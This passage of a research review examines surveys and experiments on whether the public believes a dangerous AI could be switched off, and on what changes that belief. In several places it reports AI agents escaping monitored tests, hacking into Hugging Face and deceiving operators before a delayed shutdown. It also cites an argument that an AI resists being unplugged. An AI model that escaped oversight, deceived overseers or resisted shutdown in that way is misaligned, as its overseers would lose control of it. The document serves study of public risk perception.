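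People may also lack a common cause to organise around. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab named shared grievances as the first of five ingredients of a successful movement. The writer argued that grievances about AI remain fragmented, partly because most people enjoy using chatbots. That would limit protest even if everyone doubted that AI could be switched off.

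Research on climate change suggests that response efficacy isn't the strongest motive for action there either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann, Falk and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action with 7,624 people. Some made the problem seem more relevant, some had people think about the future, and some told them that their actions would make a difference. Stressing the problem's relevance to other people worked best for getting participants to share news articles about it. If AI is similar, convincing people that a shutdown law would work might matter less than convincing them that their friends and families care about it.

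### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to have experimentally changed either belief and then measured support for policy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close, since its participants read texts about AI and then answered questions about the loss of human control and how far safety testing can reduce harm. But it tested the effect of describing AI in humanlike terms, not the effect of believing that people could shut it down. Field's survey of experts found only a correlation between believing that AI can be switched off and being less worried about it.

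The survey data that Bullock and colleagues used are public, so researchers could check how people's answers to the question about controlling all versions of an AI relate to their worry and their support for regulation. The published analysis averages that question with the other two questions about companies, which hides any effect of its own. Analyzing it separately would be a good first step, though it would still leave cause and effect unclear.

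An experiment could settle more. All the participants would read the same short account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but half would read at the end that OpenAI shut the agents down and that the harm was modest. The other half would read that OpenAI began stopping its tests 22 days after an alarm. Both endings are true, so no one would be deceived, and the danger would be the same in both versions.

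Each participant would also read one of three paragraphs about government. The first would describe how an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, and would suggest that officials will do the same again. The second would explain that a law could let officials stop a dangerous AI, but that Congress hasn't passed one and may not unless voters ask for it. The third wouldn't mention stopping AI. The first paragraph encourages the government-response belief, while the second encourages belief in response efficacy without promising that anyone will act. If readers of the first paragraph signed fewer petitions than readers of the third, and readers of the second signed more, each theory would be right about a different kind of confidence.

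The researchers would first check that the texts had changed the beliefs. They would then ask about worry, about a mild policy such as independent safety standards, and about a costly one such as halting development. Finally, they would ask participants to sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and e-mail address, because it is easy just to tell a researcher that they would sign. If about a quarter normally signed, each paragraph would need around 1,250 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points. The experiment would need about 3,750 people in total, only slightly more than the British trial.

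The story about the 22 days might make people angry with OpenAI, and that anger could lead them to act regardless of what they believed about off switches. A second experiment could avoid this by describing a shutdown that fails even though nobody was careless, such as an attempt to recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it. If readers stopped believing in the off switch but were no more worried than before, the belief probably wasn't what had kept them calm.

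## What changes these beliefs

Researchers have tested many messages about AI on the public, but they nearly always measure how much people worry or which policies they support, and rarely ask whether people still expect someone to stop a dangerous AI. The evidence on what changes the two beliefs is therefore indirect. It suggests that a real incident can persuade people who dismiss warnings from AI executives, and that one recommended way of explaining AI probably strengthens the belief that operators will switch off a dangerous AI.

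### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, one on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the other on 13 and 20 August. The American research company played scripts about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions.

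The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", because the new script gave a real example of a danger that had sounded like conjecture in July.

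Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the CAIS statement and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Listeners may also suspect the motives of an executive who warns that AI could kill everyone but keeps building it. They don't have to trust OpenAI's executives to believe the break-in happened, because METR spent six days investigating it, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

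However, the August script differed from the July one in two other ways, either of which could have helped. It admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Participants found many of the claims in an optimistic script hard to believe, but Engagious was looking for a story that wins support for safety rules and may not have given that script the strongest arguments.

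The story of the break-in also seems to have changed people's minds about whether AI could be dangerous, which is a different question from whether anyone could stop it. Engagious's outline of the script mentions the escape, the hacking and the deception, but not how the incident ended. A participant could be horrified and still assume that OpenAI could easily shut the AI down. Someone who wanted to challenge that assumption would have to describe the 22 days between the alarm in June and OpenAI's first steps to stop the tests.

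### What people mean when they ask for a kill switch

The scripts ended with six proposals. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would have to report incidents and have a "kill switch" for crises. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific measures.

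The participants who wanted a law requiring a kill switch may have thought that AI companies lacked one, or that any sensible company already had one and the law should make sure of it. Engagious didn't report which. Their support for the law doesn't show that they doubted the switch existed, because people often support laws requiring things they assume are already there. Most cinema-goers, for example, would vote to require fire exits, and most of them assume that every cinema has some.

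The proposal might also change what people believe. A politician who calls for a kill switch implies that engineers can build one that works. The AI Kill Switch Act would do less to help anyone notice the danger, and it couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model, but its name suggests something simpler and more complete. Newsom's worry in 2024 that a law could give the public "a false sense of security" applies to the name even if the bill is good.

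The effect may depend on whether the bill passes. While it is pending, its supporters have to argue that the country lacks a reliable way to stop a dangerous AI, which should weaken the switch-off belief among people who listen to them. The debate also attracts critics such as Gates, who tell the public that the idea is naive. If the bill became law, its supporters would have a reason to say the problem was solved. But many people would never hear that it had passed, since few people anywhere can name a law on AI.

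A law would probably not have reassured some of the liberals, who feared that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Nobody seems to have measured people's belief that a dangerous AI would be switched off before and after they hear about a kill-switch bill, although a pollster could do so with two extra questions.

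### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

The largest research project on how to explain AI to Americans had a different purpose, which was to help people understand that AI can reproduce society's biases. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, conducted the research with 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024 and described it in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

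The institute had begun with 25 long interviews. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, found that people saw technology as objective and well meant, and assumed it did harm only when somebody intended it to. They were open to some government action, but mainly to catch "bad actors", and so underestimated the need to manage AI collectively. The 2026 report found the same assumption. People who think this way have little reason to ask whether an operator could stop its own AI, because they picture the operator as the one who would stop it.

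Many people also saw AI as a rival to humans that works on its own. To correct this, the FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over" were "seemingly reassured" when they read this, and began to describe AI as a technology that humans can control. The institute counts this as a success because it moved the conversation from "unrealized dystopian concerns" to harms that people already suffer.

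The definition may therefore spread the switch-off belief, because an ordinary reader who learns that AI has no awareness will naturally but wrongly conclude that it has no reason to resist. Omohundro's chess robot isn't conscious, but it resists being unplugged because it can't win games once unplugged. Few people know this argument, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Field found that only 21% of AI experts had heard of the term, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

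Believing that humans can control AI might make someone complacent, or it might lead them to ask which humans are in control. Some of the institute's interviewees reacted in the second way. After reading that AI "amplifies" society's biases, they suggested more government regulation and better training for programmers.

FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments give firmer evidence than its interviews, though the effects were small. Its methods supplement describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. The researchers set quotas for age, income, party and other characteristics but didn't weight the results. They randomly assigned people to read one of 32 short messages or nothing.

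Two messages stressed that people choose the data, design the system, monitor the results and "ensure it is working as designed". Readers of one message agreed 4.4% less than the control group that AI doesn't need humans, and readers of the other agreed 6.2% less, but one of these differences missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, a few such differences would appear by chance. The messages also make the supervision of AI sound more dependable than it is. In July 2026 the agents escaped from tests that people at OpenAI were monitoring.

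The same experiments came close to testing the government-response belief. One message said that government had a responsibility to make AI safe and was failing in it. The researchers asked whether government *can* reduce bias in AI and whether it *will* pass laws to do so, two claims that pollsters usually don't separate. They also asked about support for policies such as audits and a new federal agency. But they combined the questions about government into a single score, and the published graphs show neither that score nor support for the policies. If the institute released those results, they would show whether telling people that government is failing makes them want more from it or expect less. The experiments were about bias, so the results might not apply to beliefs about catastrophe.

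### Before and after an article

The earliest experiments on warnings about extinction came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of such dangers. Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarises her 2023 paper.

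A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven articles and videos on 350 Americans. It added a rating of concern from 0 to 10, which rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points depending on the item, according to Existential Risk Observatory. Participants also gave their views on a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4, then the most advanced model. The table gives the averages from both studies. Its figures on a pause come from Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

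| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction within a century (first study) | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| AI companies should pause (follow-up) | 24% | 39% |
| Government should impose a pause if companies don't (follow-up) | 22% | 35% |

These studies had no control group. Participants answered a question, read an alarming article and immediately answered the same question again, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The samples also weren't weighted to match the population, although Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. Since the conservatives in Engagious's groups were harder to persuade, people in a more typical sample might have changed their views less.

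The follow-up asked people who opposed a pause for their reasons. The Existential Risk Observatory charted the answers but doesn't discuss them in its written analysis, which never mentions switching AI off. The open-ended answers that Public First and Rethink Priorities collected remain the best evidence that people cite the ability to switch AI off as a reason not to worry.

One result may bear on the belief that government will step in. One of the seven items was a Fox News video titled "White House responds to concerns about AI development". Its viewers raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by about eight points, as much as readers of an article in *The Economist*, but their concern rose by only 0.7 points, the smallest increase for any item. People might react this way if they learned of a danger and also saw that the government was dealing with it. The Existential Risk Observatory's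 simpler explanation is that fewer participants trusted Fox News than the other outlets. It also notes that a few very high estimates could have pulled up the average. Only 50 people watched the video, so the pattern is only a reason to run a proper experiment.

### More people name AI unprompted

For almost four years, the Existential Risk Observatory has also repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The share who included AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest survey, taken after the incidents of summer 2026, according to the organization's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

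The last two surveys each had 300 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point rise, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The Existential Risk Observatory's author suspects that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" caused the rise. That fits what happened in Engagious's focus groups, but so many other things changed in 2026 that the survey can't isolate the effect of the incidents. The samples come from Prolific, so the trend is more informative than the level, and the author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

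The word "aware" in the title is also too strong. As a reader of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected, a person can know about the danger but think three others more likely. The question is an equally poor measure of the belief that people could *always* switch AI off. Someone who lists AI as a possible cause of extinction probably doubts this, but they might instead be thinking of deliberate misuse.

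### Do people give up when they lose the reassurance?

A person who no longer believes that somebody will stop a dangerous AI might demand safeguards, or might decide that nothing can be done. Conklin and colleagues addressed the second reaction by advising campaigners to explain how solutions work "to avoid fatalism". Some of their interviewees already thought AI would almost inevitably replace human activities. The advice is sensible, but they presented it as an initial recommendation that needed more research.

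Experiments so far show little sign of despair. In the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, people became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a pause. One of the two largest increases, 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, was among people who read "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down", a bleak essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against advanced AI. The essay may have frightened them, but it also proposed a policy they could vote for.

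Witte's theory of fear implies that a message pairing danger with a remedy should work best, but the evidence is mixed. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article, which gave only bad news, and the hopeful article both made readers slightly more willing to engage with the subject. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports no such increase for the article that combined fear and hope, which came closest to what the theory recommends. That article may simply have been less well written.

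Explaining why AI is difficult to control can also increase support for regulation. In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell a loyal manager from a schemer, and may be unable to reverse a mistake by the time they are old enough to see it. Similarly, people might discover that an AI was dangerous only after they had lost the power to stop it. After reading the article, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a persuasive article may exaggerate how much it changed their minds, but these readers were evidently not resigned to the danger.

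Polls suggest that people can lose confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do so. About two thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, and about two thirds want more regulation, so roughly a third or more must hold both views. Similarly, Engagious found that some conservative men feared nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

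None of this research tested the fatalism objection directly. The experiments mostly made people who hadn't thought much about AI more afraid of it, whereas the objection concerns people who accept the danger but stay calm because they trust someone to shut the AI off. Losing that trust could affect them differently. The researchers also measured people's intentions within minutes of the reading, when despair may not have had time to set in. None of them reports asking whether people felt that nothing could be done.

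An accurate account of the off switch needn't leave people hopeless, because the developers of closed models can still shut them down in most circumstances. METR warned that this may not last. Campaigners could tell people that operators can usually stop an AI today but may lose that ability unless somebody protects it. This would contradict the belief that operators can always switch an AI off, while still giving people something to ask for. A researcher could test that message against a warning only that the off switch will fail, and question the same people again a month later.
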